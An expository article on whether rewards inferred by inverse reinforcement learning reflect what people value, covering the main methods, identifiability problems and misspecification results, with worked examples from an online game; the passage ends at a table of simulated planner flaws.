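# Can reward learned from human demonstrations be trusted to reflect what people value? Evidence from inverse reinforcement learning in games and robotics

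## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and what could check it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers people's possible aims from their behaviour. A researcher records someone's actions, assumes some link between aims and actions, and computes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. This function would explain the behaviour if the person were pursuing that reward over time. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists uses that include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres and predicting taxi routes. These uses need only good flying or good predictions. Some researchers also want the learned reward to describe what the person values, which is harder to establish.

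Suppose an online game offers a player a team quest and a solo quest every evening, and over 100 evenings the player picks the team quest 73 times. These choices could mean that the player likes company, that team quests pay better, that the player's friends expect help, or that the solo quests are badly designed. The same player might say, if asked, that solo quests are more fun, and might later wish to have spent fewer evenings on either.

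### The problem in reverse

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that earns a lot of it. It usually models the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a situation *s* (in the game, the character's level, the quests on offer and who is online) and takes an action *a*. The policy, π(a | s), is the probability of each action in each situation, so the player's policy at the quest board is 0.73 for the team and 0.27 for going alone. The action brings a reward r(s, a) and changes the situation, often partly by chance. Later rewards count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. The action's value, Q(s, a), is the reward it brings now plus the discounted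 reward likely to follow.

Reward is easy to confuse with value, which also includes future rewards. A dull team quest may have a higher value than a fun one because it earns a sword that makes the next month of quests more fun.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, raised the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it precisely as finding a reward that observed, optimal behaviour maximises in a Markov decision process whose reward is missing. They wanted to let machines acquire skills from experts and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, they proposed choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Finding that reward is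 a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

However, a player who always acts optimally will mix two actions in the same situation only if both are equally good. Under that assumption, choosing team quests 73 times in 100 implies a value difference of zero, and so would choosing them 51 or 99 times. To learn anything from the figure of 73, a method has to allow for choices that are suboptimal or appear to be.

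### Features and their totals

A separate reward for every situation is hopeless in a game with millions of them. Most of the classic methods assume instead that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, which are measured aspects of the situation:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

For the player, φ₁ might be 1 when teammates are present and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ might be the gold earned. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. The researcher chooses the features, and the algorithm finds only the weights. A motive with no feature of its own can therefore affect the result only by changing the weight of a feature that correlates with it.

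In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify how a good driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and other factors. Their method instead uses feature totals, meaning the discounted sum of each feature over a demonstration, averaged across demonstrations. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature totals. A learner whose totals are close to the demonstrator's must therefore earn nearly as much reward, whatever the true weights are. If the distance between the two lists of totals is at most ε, and the absolute weights add up to no more than 1, the two values differ by at most ε.

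The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outdoes every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls to ε or below. Some mixture of the collected policies then nearly matches the demonstrator's totals. Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This is acceptable for training an apprentice driver, but not for learning why a player joins team quests, because two sets of weights that produce the same totals may imply quite different motives.

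Totals also discard the order of events. A player who took 73 team quests in a row and then 27 solo quests has the same undiscounted totals as one who mixed them throughout, even though the first player may have switched because of a quarrel with the team.

### Choosing better actions more often

The common way to allow for imperfect choices is to treat the person as Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses better actions more often, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value times a consistency parameter β:

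P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The denominator sums over all the actions a′ open to the person. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person gets closer to always taking the best action. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined a rule of this kind with prior knowledge. Their method gives each candidate reward a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how likely that reward makes the recorded actions. The result is a probability distribution over rewards, and its width shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains after the demonstrations.

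With only two actions the formula becomes very simple. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms leaves

ln [P(team) / P(solo)] = β [Q(team) − Q(solo)]

For the player, the left-hand side is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 0.99. If β is 1, the team quest is worth about 1 unit more than the solo quest. A difference of 2 units would produce about 88 team quests in 100, and a difference of 3 units would produce about 95.

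The difference of 1 is a rough estimate, and its unit has no meaning outside the model. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference, so the difference halves if β is 2 and rises to about 10 if β is 0.1, which would describe a very erratic player. A hundred choices also leave a fair amount of statistical uncertainty. If the evenings are independent of one another, a 95% interval for the difference (with β = 1) runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. The difference is also in value, which includes future rewards, so it reflects the sword as well as the company.

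### Whole paths, and neural networks

The Boltzmann rule above works one action at a time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead. They started from feature totals. Many probability distributions over paths have the same totals as the demonstrations, and most of them favour some paths over others for no reason in the data. Ziebart and colleagues took the distribution with the highest entropy, that is, the most evenly spread one that still matches the totals. Where every action has a certain outcome, it has the form

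P(path) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ)

where f₁ to fₖ are the feature totals of that path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and higher reward makes a path exponentially more likely.

To fit the weights, the computer starts with a trial set. It works backwards from the destination to calculate the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to calculate how often each situation occurs, and compares the resulting feature totals with the recorded ones. If the real drivers covered more miles of interstate than the model predicts, the computer raises the weight on interstate miles. It stops when the totals match, at which point no other weights would make the recorded paths more probable.

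For a single choice like the player's, the action rule and the path rule agree, but they differ over sequences of choices. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a first stretch before dividing. The path rule gives each route a probability of one third. The action rule divides the probability at each junction, so it gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. The same record of driving can therefore yield somewhat different weights under the two rules, regardless of which rule better describes how drivers choose.

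Adversarial IRL replaces the hand-picked features with neural networks. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), a discriminator network learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy until the discriminator fails. The score inside the discriminator has the form g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next situation. After training, g should hold the reward and h whatever depends on how one situation leads to another, so the researcher keeps only g. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated four-legged walker lost the use of two legs. A policy from an earlier adversarial method failed completely, while the reward g let the walker learn a new crawling gait. The proof that g matches the true reward,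 up to a constant, requires that an action always have the same outcome in a given situation and that the reward depend on the situation alone. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the restriction on the reward. Rawat and Rust think economic settings rarely meet these conditions. They describe a 2026 study of serial fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang that relaxes them by fixing the reader's payoff for stopping at zero and measuring all other rewards against it.

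### The economists' version

Economists had already reached nearly the same formulas through dynamic discrete choice, a method for estimating preferences from sequences of choices. It arose in the 1980s, more than a decade before IRL. In its models, a person always takes the best action but has reasons the analyst cannot observe, which the analyst represents by adding a random term to the value of each action. If these terms follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule, with β equal to 1 divided by the scale of the terms. Rawat and Rust call the later, causal form of maximum-entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to this model.

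The three accounts all give 0.99 for a single choice, but they explain the 27 solo quests differently. An economist treats them as correct choices, made on evenings when something unrecorded made a solo quest the better choice, such as friends being offline or dinner being ten minutes away. Rawat and Rust read Ramachandran and Amir as treating departures from the best action as errors. Maximum-entropy IRL treats them as the randomness that remains once the totals match. None of the formulas accounts for whether the player regrets those 27 evenings, although this bears directly on what the player values.

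### Four readings of a learned reward

Suppose a researcher has fitted a reward to the player's record and found a large weight on the presence of teammates. On the most modest reading, the reward and the choice rule together predict what the player will do, and nothing in the player's mind needs to correspond to the reward. A stronger reading treats the weight as a motive, so that the player joins partly because teammates are there. The player might not admit to this motive or even notice it.

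The researcher may instead treat the weight as a stated preference and expect the player to say, when asked, that company matters a great deal. People often have to guess at their own motives, and they sometimes prefer a flattering answer, so this reading can be wrong even when the motive reading is right. The most demanding reading is that the weight reflects a considered value, something the player would endorse on reflection and with the relevant information, such as how many hours the team quests take. Philosophers and economists dispute how choices, preferences and values relate, but these readings can clearly diverge. A player may join team quests out of duty to a guild, say that solo quests are more enjoyable, and decide on reflection that staying loyal to the guild was worth it.

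Researchers do not always say which reading they intend, but Ramachandran and Amir distinguish cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself, as in preference elicitation, from cases where the reward is a step towards a policy. A reward that is good enough for deriving a policy is not necessarily an accurate account of someone's preferences.

### Five ways to check

The cleanest check replaces the human with a programmed agent. A researcher writes down a reward, programs the agent to pursue it, and tests whether IRL can recover the reward from the agent's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng ran such a test on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks, only a few of which carried any reward. Each move failed 30% of the time. They measured how much of the hidden reward the learner earned compared with the expert, rather than the accuracy of the reward weights it had found.

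Arora and Doshi discuss ways to measure whether a method has recovered the true reward. The distance between the true and learned reward values is of little use, because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the best policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour if they differ in a few places. Counting the situations in which the two policies disagree can also mislead, because a single wrong action may ruin the whole task. A third measure, the inverse learning error, is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, both judged by the true reward. Even an error of zero does not prove the learned reward right, since the two policies may differ and both be optimal. Passing a test under a suitable measure shows that a method works on agents that behave as its designer assumed, or on agents with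 flaws the researcher built in, but it does not show that people behave that way.

One check is to give a volunteer a goal, such as landing a simulated craft on a pad, and compare the learned reward with the instruction. People make slips and lose concentration, so a match is evidence that the behaviour model can handle real human execution, at least on that task. However, the instruction is only a proxy for what the volunteer wants. Some volunteers also want to finish early or look skilful, and a learned reward that captured this would score worse even though it was correct. A match is also weak evidence about values, because the experimenter supplied the goal.

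Most work outside the laboratory tests an inferred reward by using it to predict unseen actions. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, fitted the reward weights to 20% of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance of the real one, compared with 72.4% when assuming that drivers take the fastest route and 77.3% with the action-by-action rule. The weights evidently capture something about these drivers' choices that travel time alone does not, but how much of it concerns motives is less clear. Ziebart and colleagues supposed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs, but their 22 features covered only road type, speed, lanes and turns. The penalty the model gives a turn could reflect danger, waiting or habit.

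Good prediction does not always require a reward. If nothing changes, a simple frequency, "team quest with probability 0.73", would forecast the player's next hundred evenings about as well as anything. Prediction is a stricter test when conditions change. If the game stops giving extra gold for team quests, a reward based on company and one based on gold lead to different forecasts, and the player's next choices can show which is more accurate. Rawat and Rust report such successes from economics, including a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin whose model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change in a field experiment. Accurate prediction under changed conditions is fair evidence that the reward has separated considerations that normally occur together. That evidence is limited to the conditions tried, and the reward can still omit a motive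 that none of them affects.

Researchers can measure stated preferences directly with a questionnaire that asks players how much company, gold and achievement matter to them, then compare the answers with the learned weights. A score from 1 to 7 and a reward weight have no common unit, so researchers often compare across people, checking whether those who say they care more about company also have larger weights on it. A pass would show that the method ranks people roughly as they rank themselves, but not that the weights are right for any one person. A failure is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the learned reward, the features, the wording of the questions, or the player's understanding of their own reasons.

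The fifth check is the person's verdict on the resulting behaviour. A researcher builds a system that pursues the learned reward, lets the person use it or ride in it, and asks whether this is what they wanted. Of the five checks, this one comes closest to testing endorsement, and it can expose a reward that predicts a habit the person would be glad to lose. However, the person is judging the reward together with the program that plans with it and the experience of using the system, so a poor planner can make a good reward look bad. A wrong reward can also pass, since different weights may produce the same behaviour in the situations the person happened to try. The conditions in which the person gives the verdict also matter a lot. If a player rates an automatic quest-picker four out of five on the first evening, that shows it made a pleasant start. It is much better evidence of a considered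 value if the player still wants it switched on after using it for a month and seeing the tally of hours.

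## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many rewards

Someone who walks from A to B may like B or may dislike A, and both explain the walk equally well (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*). Watching the same walk a thousand times would not show which is true. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data on behaviour would single it out, and most rewards are not identifiable, even when the person is perfectly rational.

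### A perfectly rational player

The least informative explanation of a player's behaviour is a reward of zero for everything. No action is then better than any other, so whatever the player does is optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best possible total, and keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set, but constant rewards always stay in it, because nobody can fall short when everything is worth the same, so further criteria are needed to exclude them.

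Rescaling is a milder problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but it prevents comparisons between people. If the weight on company is 2 for one player and 1 for another, the first player does not necessarily care more about company.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

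The player receives γΦ(s′) on entering a situation and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. The later amount is discounted by γ, so the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting situation remains, which the player's choices cannot change.

In one version of the online game, the player can be at the quest board, on a team quest, or alone in the field. At the board, the player either signs up with a team or accepts a solo quest, and both choices lead back to the board after one more step. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Accepting a solo quest brings an immediate reward of 6. Playing with the team brings 10, one step after signing up, and everything else brings 0. Signing up is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 6 for going solo, so the player signs up. Together, these rewards are called the company reward.

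Now set Φ to 10 for the team quest and 0 elsewhere. Signing up brings 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and playing brings 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. The comparison at the board is still 9 against 6. Under this sign-up reward, however, the player enjoys joining a team and gets nothing from playing with it. No record of evenings in this game could separate the two motives. (Adding 5 to every reward is also a case of shaping, with a potential of −50 everywhere.)

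In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) describe a further source of ambiguity. Reward can move between an action's possible outcomes as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. If no sign-up has ever fallen through, a researcher can attach any reward to a failed one. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, this kind of redistribution, and positive rescaling.

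Noise in the player's choices helps narrow down the reward. If the player is Boltzmann-rational with a known consistency β, the zero reward predicts 50 team quests in 100, so a count of 73 is strong evidence against it. The only ambiguities left are shaping and redistribution, and neither changes the ranking of policies. A researcher with exactly the right behaviour model and enough data would therefore learn a reward that is safe to plan with in that game.

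A reward that fits the player's behaviour in one game may not be safe to use in another. Suppose half of all sign-ups start to fail, leaving the player alone with nothing. Under the company reward, signing up is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, and the player should switch to solo quests. If the researcher has attached the reward to the act of signing up, signing up is still worth 9 and the player should keep doing it.

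Rawat and Rust describe a reward that always fits in the economists' model. It assigns each action the logarithm of that action's probability. The player's team quest gets ln 0.73, or about −0.31, and the solo quest gets ln 0.27, or about −1.31. The difference is again 0.99 and the fit is perfect, but these rewards are only the player's choice frequencies on a logarithmic scale.

### Adding a planner

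The discussion so far has assumed that the person pursues the reward well, or at least in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They also assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more data cannot help. A pair is compatible if its planner, given its reward, produces the observed policy. A planner may ignore its reward and produce the observed policy regardless, so every possible reward belongs to some compatible pair.

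Three such pairs are especially simple to construct if each of the player's 100 evenings is treated as a separate situation. A greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the reward is 1 for whatever the player did that evening and 0 for the alternative, this planner reproduces all 73 team quests and all 27 solo quests, and the pair implies that the player is perfectly rational. An indifferent planner outputs the same record whatever the reward, so it can be paired with a reward of zero, which implies that the player wants nothing. An anti-rational planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It reproduces the record if the reward is −1 for whatever the player did and 0 for the alternative, and this pair implies that the player chose wrongly every evening.

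Any sensible account of the player also has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. The opposite account reverses the reward, and it reverses the planner so that the planner treats every reward as its negative. The two reversals cancel. For example, the same behaviour could come from a player who likes company and usually chooses well, or from one who dislikes company and usually chooses badly.

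These explanations look contrived, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy in a single operation, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three contrived pairs needs only the policy plus a line or two of code, such as "reward 1 if the action matches the policy", so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the account it reverses, so it is about as simple as that account.

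Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the contrived ones. A sensible account has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time, so choosing one account takes information that the policy does not contain. Centuries of work have also failed to produce a short description of human planning. The conjecture is therefore plausible, although someone may yet find such a description. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity alone cannot choose between a reward and its mirror image, because the two are equally complex.

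The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is written as a single character, so the results cover only languages that express basic operations briefly. Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. The contrived pairs remain simple when running time is counted, and limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner favours pairs in which that part is trivial. Requiring the reward and planner to be equally complex excludes all three pairs but allows hybrids that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

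The loss in practice could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to a machine that has no information about which reward is correct. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

### Four readings of 73 in 100

The player's 73 team quests fit all of these descriptions:

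| Player | Value of team quest minus solo quest | Link from value to choice | Better quest for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly consistent | 1 | β = 1 | Team |
| Less consistent | 2 | β = ½ | Team |
| Anti-rational | −1 | β = −1 | Solo |
| Creature of habit | 0 | Team with probability 0.73, whatever the values | Either |

The two consistent players differ only in scale, which matters if someone has to weigh this player's wishes against another person's. The other two descriptions lead to different advice.

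Experiments can refute a particular habit or bias, but not every alternative explanation of the player's behaviour. If the game pays more gold for solo quests and the player then takes more of them, that rules out a fixed habit of 0.73. But an anti-rational player who dislikes gold would respond in the same way, and an indifferent planner can contain one figure for the old pay and another for the new. No experiment can distinguish the anti-rational player from its mirror image, a rational player who likes gold, because the two always behave the same way.

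A mixture of causes is more realistic than a player who steadily pursues what they hate. Some of the 73 evenings may reflect a liking for company, and others may reflect habit or the placement of team quests at the top of the board. The behaviour alone does not show how many evenings each cause explains, for the same reason that it does not rule out a player who pursues what they hate.

### Which wrong assumptions do damage

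In practice, a researcher picks one behaviour model and hopes it is close enough to how people behave. Skalse and Abate worked out how far people can depart from the standard models before the learned reward goes wrong. They used a lenient test, in which the learned reward must have the same best policies as the true reward, and a strict one, in which it must rank all policies in the same order.

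A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error under either standard. The Boltzmann-rational model meets the lenient standard if, in every situation, the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. The exact percentages do not matter, so 60 team quests in 100 would do as well as 73 or 95. The guarantee no longer holds if a bias makes an inferior action the most common one, as strong habits and temptations tend to do.

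Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of β, which rescales the estimated differences but preserves the ranking. A player who chooses carefully early in the evening and carelessly later has no single β, so the guarantee does not apply. The maximum-entropy model likewise tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. In the three-situation game, for example, the company reward and the sign-up reward are indistinguishable when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, signing up is worth 5 under the company reward, which is less than the 6 for a solo quest, but it is still worth 9 under the sign-up reward. A researcher who wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 therefore treats the two rewards as equivalent, even though they would lead the real player to choose different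 quests.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a small error in the assumed discount factor, γ, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, the standard models are not guaranteed to infer a reward less than 0.5 from the true one.

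A tiny error in γ can matter this much because potentials can be enormous. If Φ is −1,000 for the team quest, signing up brings −900 and playing brings 1,010. At γ = 0.9, the total is −900 + 909 = 9, as before. At γ = 0.89, it is −900 + 898.9 = −1.1, so the player should go solo, even though signing up is still worth 8.9 under the company reward.

No sensible researcher would accept a reward of −900 for putting one's name on a list. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these results, provided that the true reward is among those allowed. Their worst-case theorems show that behaviour and a nearly correct model are not enough to prevent large errors, but they do not show how often a method with reasonable limits on the reward would make one.

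Small errors in the observed behaviour are also a problem, because they can reverse the inferred preference. If the player likes the two quests almost equally, an error could change the record from 51 team quests in 100 to 49, which implies the opposite preference. This mistake does the player little harm, since the two quests are worth almost the same to them.

The discount factor is a particular worry because people may not discount exponentially, which means by a fixed factor γ at each step. In many behavioural studies, hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, fits people's choices better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward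 of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before buying, which is better than going home for 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

Someone who does not foresee this will buy the membership and then go home. A researcher who assumes exponential discounting and no mistakes would have to conclude that the person does not mind paying for a membership they don't use. Knowing the right discount rule does not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate proved that, for any form of non-exponential discounting, behaviour generally leaves the reward too uncertain to identify the right optimal policy. It is also unclear which policy is the right one, since the person wants to exercise before buying the membership and wants to go home afterwards.

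### Assumptions about psychology

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning rewards requires what they call normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. Much recent work provides such assumptions, though not always under that name.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people attend unevenly to the features of a task, which is much more believable than assuming equal attention. A low weight on a feature may then mean that the demonstrator overlooked it, not that they don't care about it. The method gives each feature its own consistency parameter and asks for further demonstrations with attention on the neglected features. It treats these demonstrations as highly informative about those features and weakly informative about the rest.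 It also assumes that the request does not change the underlying reward, which could be false if being asked to think about a feature makes people care about it more.

Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that changes least often over time, or that uses the fewest features. Kim and colleagues use the stated limits on each demonstrator's shortfall. Both approaches narrow the set of possible rewards considerably, but both can exclude the true one, as happens when a limit is too strict. Preferring simple rewards is reasonable in Shehab and colleagues' setting, where the planner is fixed in advance, but it would not help if the planner were also uncertain.

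Better psychology should reduce the errors but is unlikely to remove them, because that would require a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an account would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science. The standard models tolerate little error, so which errors remain matters a great deal.

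### Behaviour in several environments

Changing the game can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour in one version. If half of the sign-ups fall through, a player with the company reward switches to solo quests, but a player with the sign-up reward does not. Rawat and Rust report a general result from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that a researcher can identify a person's reward up to a constant by observing that person in two environments whose dynamics differ enough.

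This is the most effective answer to potential shaping, and researchers can act on it. But the environments must differ enough. Suppose only 1% of sign-ups fall through. With β = 1, the company reward predicts signing up on about 94.8% of evenings and the sign-up reward on about 95.3%. Telling them apart would take roughly 10,000 evenings. Rawat and Rust cite 2024 work in which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the general point that, with finite data, the error in the reward depends on how much the environments differ.

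The result also requires that the reward and the behaviour model stay the same in both environments, and that the researcher know how the player understands each environment. A player who has not noticed that sign-ups now fail will behave as before, whatever the reward. Extra environments also do not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

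### Separating beliefs from preferences

A player's beliefs about the game can distort the learned reward as much as a wrong discount factor can. Suppose half of the sign-ups have always fallen through, but the player thinks they all succeed. The player values a team quest at 9 and the alternative at 6, and chooses accordingly. A researcher who uses the true odds and already knows the other rewards would explain those choices by solving 0.9 × 0.5 × x = 9, which gives x = 20, twice what the player actually gets from a team quest.

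Opposite rewards can explain the same action if the person's beliefs differ too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may be going by the odds, in which case she expects to win and wants the money. Or she may take Bob's confidence as a sign that she will lose, and call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win.

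Economists most often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which a researcher can estimate from data. This assumption is fairly safe for someone who has played the same game for months and seen many sign-ups fail, but much less safe for a beginner or for rare events. Even the ordinary logit model, the economists' form of the Boltzmann rule, involves an assumption of this sort. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) treats the model as a special case that requires extra assumptions about what people knew when they chose.

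Another approach assumes the reward is known and infers beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They then inferred from serve directions what servers believe about their chances, and they attribute suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. The method works because the rules of tennis supply a believable reward, so it offers little help when the reward itself is in question.

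To identify the discount factor, researchers can look for something that changes future rewards without changing present ones. In the online game, this might be an announcement that the sword at the end of a series of team quests will be twice as powerful. Tonight's quest is no more fun than before, so any change in tonight's choice reflects the weight the player gives to the future. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, analyse when such variation is enough. They also cite Magnac and Thesmar's earlier result that, without such restrictions on rewards, no data on choices could prove these models wrong.

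Economists often also fix the reward of one action in every situation, as Lee, Sudhir and Wang did with the reader's payoff for stopping. If the discount factor and the beliefs are known, the choice probabilities then determine the remaining rewards. If a researcher sets the reward for logging off to zero, but it is a relief on some evenings and a disappointment on others, the other rewards will be wrong even though the model fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about changed conditions are correct anyway, because every reward that fits the data implies them. The ambiguity still matters for anyone who wants to know why the player joins the team.

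### How people read one another

People constantly infer what others want from their behaviour, and they often agree. When a friend buys a gym membership and never goes, most people conclude that the friend wanted to get fit but lacked willpower, not that the friend wanted to pay for a gym without using it. Such agreement might seem impossible if behaviour fitted every reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. People who agree about a friend's motives must share assumptions that go beyond both the behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Psychologists have tried to describe some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust mention research by Baker and colleagues that models observers as running a planner in reverse to infer which goals and beliefs, including false beliefs, would have led a reasonable person to act that way. This is close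 to IRL with a richer behaviour model.

People's success in reading each other is good evidence that usable assumptions exist and that a machine could be given some of them. It is weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, because observers can agree by making the same mistake. Two people might agree on why a friend bought a gym membership and both miss that it was to please a partner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also have evidence that a record of actions leaves out, since they can see the friend's face when someone mentions the gym, and they can ask.

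## Simulated people with known flaws

Researchers cannot easily use human volunteers to test whether IRL copes with human error, because they cannot check what reward a volunteer is pursuing, and asking does not settle it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that a bias may distort people's reports as well as their actions, and that experimenters who misjudge the bias would stay mistaken about what their subjects want. Experimenters also cannot make a volunteer short-sighted for a test. In a simulation, the researcher programs both the reward and the flaw, and can therefore measure exactly the error in the reward that IRL infers.

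### Random and systematic error

Suppose the player in the online game is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and values solo quests 1 unit more than team quests. With no other mistakes, this player picks the team quest on about 27% of evenings. Suppose the player also misjudges how long team quests take, by enough to shift their apparent value by 2 units.

If the misjudgement favours team quests on half the evenings and solo quests on the other half, the team quest seems better by 1 on the first kind of evening and worse by 3 on the second. The player picks it 73% of the time on the first kind and 5% on the second, or about 39% overall. A researcher who assumes β = 1 infers a preference for solo quests of 0.45. This is in the right direction but too small, because the player's choices are noisier than β = 1 implies.

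If the player underestimates the length of team quests every evening, these quests always seem better by 1, and the player picks them 73 times in 100. The researcher now infers a preference of 1 for team quests, the reverse of the truth. More data makes the researcher almost certain of this wrong answer, with the 95% interval narrowing to between 0.95 and 1.04 after 10,000 evenings.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

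### Eight flaws

A perfect planner finds the value V of each situation by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, until the values settle:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

An optimal planner averages the reward plus the discounted future value over each action's possible outcomes, then takes the action with the highest average. Chan and colleagues made eight flawed planners by changing one part of this calculation at a time. Each has a parameter that sets the strength of the flaw.

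| Flaw | What changes |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The agent takes better actions more often, instead of always taking the best |
| Illusion of control | The agent raises each outcome's probability to the power n and rescales, so that n above 1 makes likely outcomes seem more certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or bad ones do |
| Prospect bias | A gain or loss of r counts as log(1 + \|r\|), and losses also carry a multiplier c |
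| Extremal bias | The best moment counts instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | γ is too low |
| Short horizon | The agent looks h steps ahead and ignores everything later |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones |

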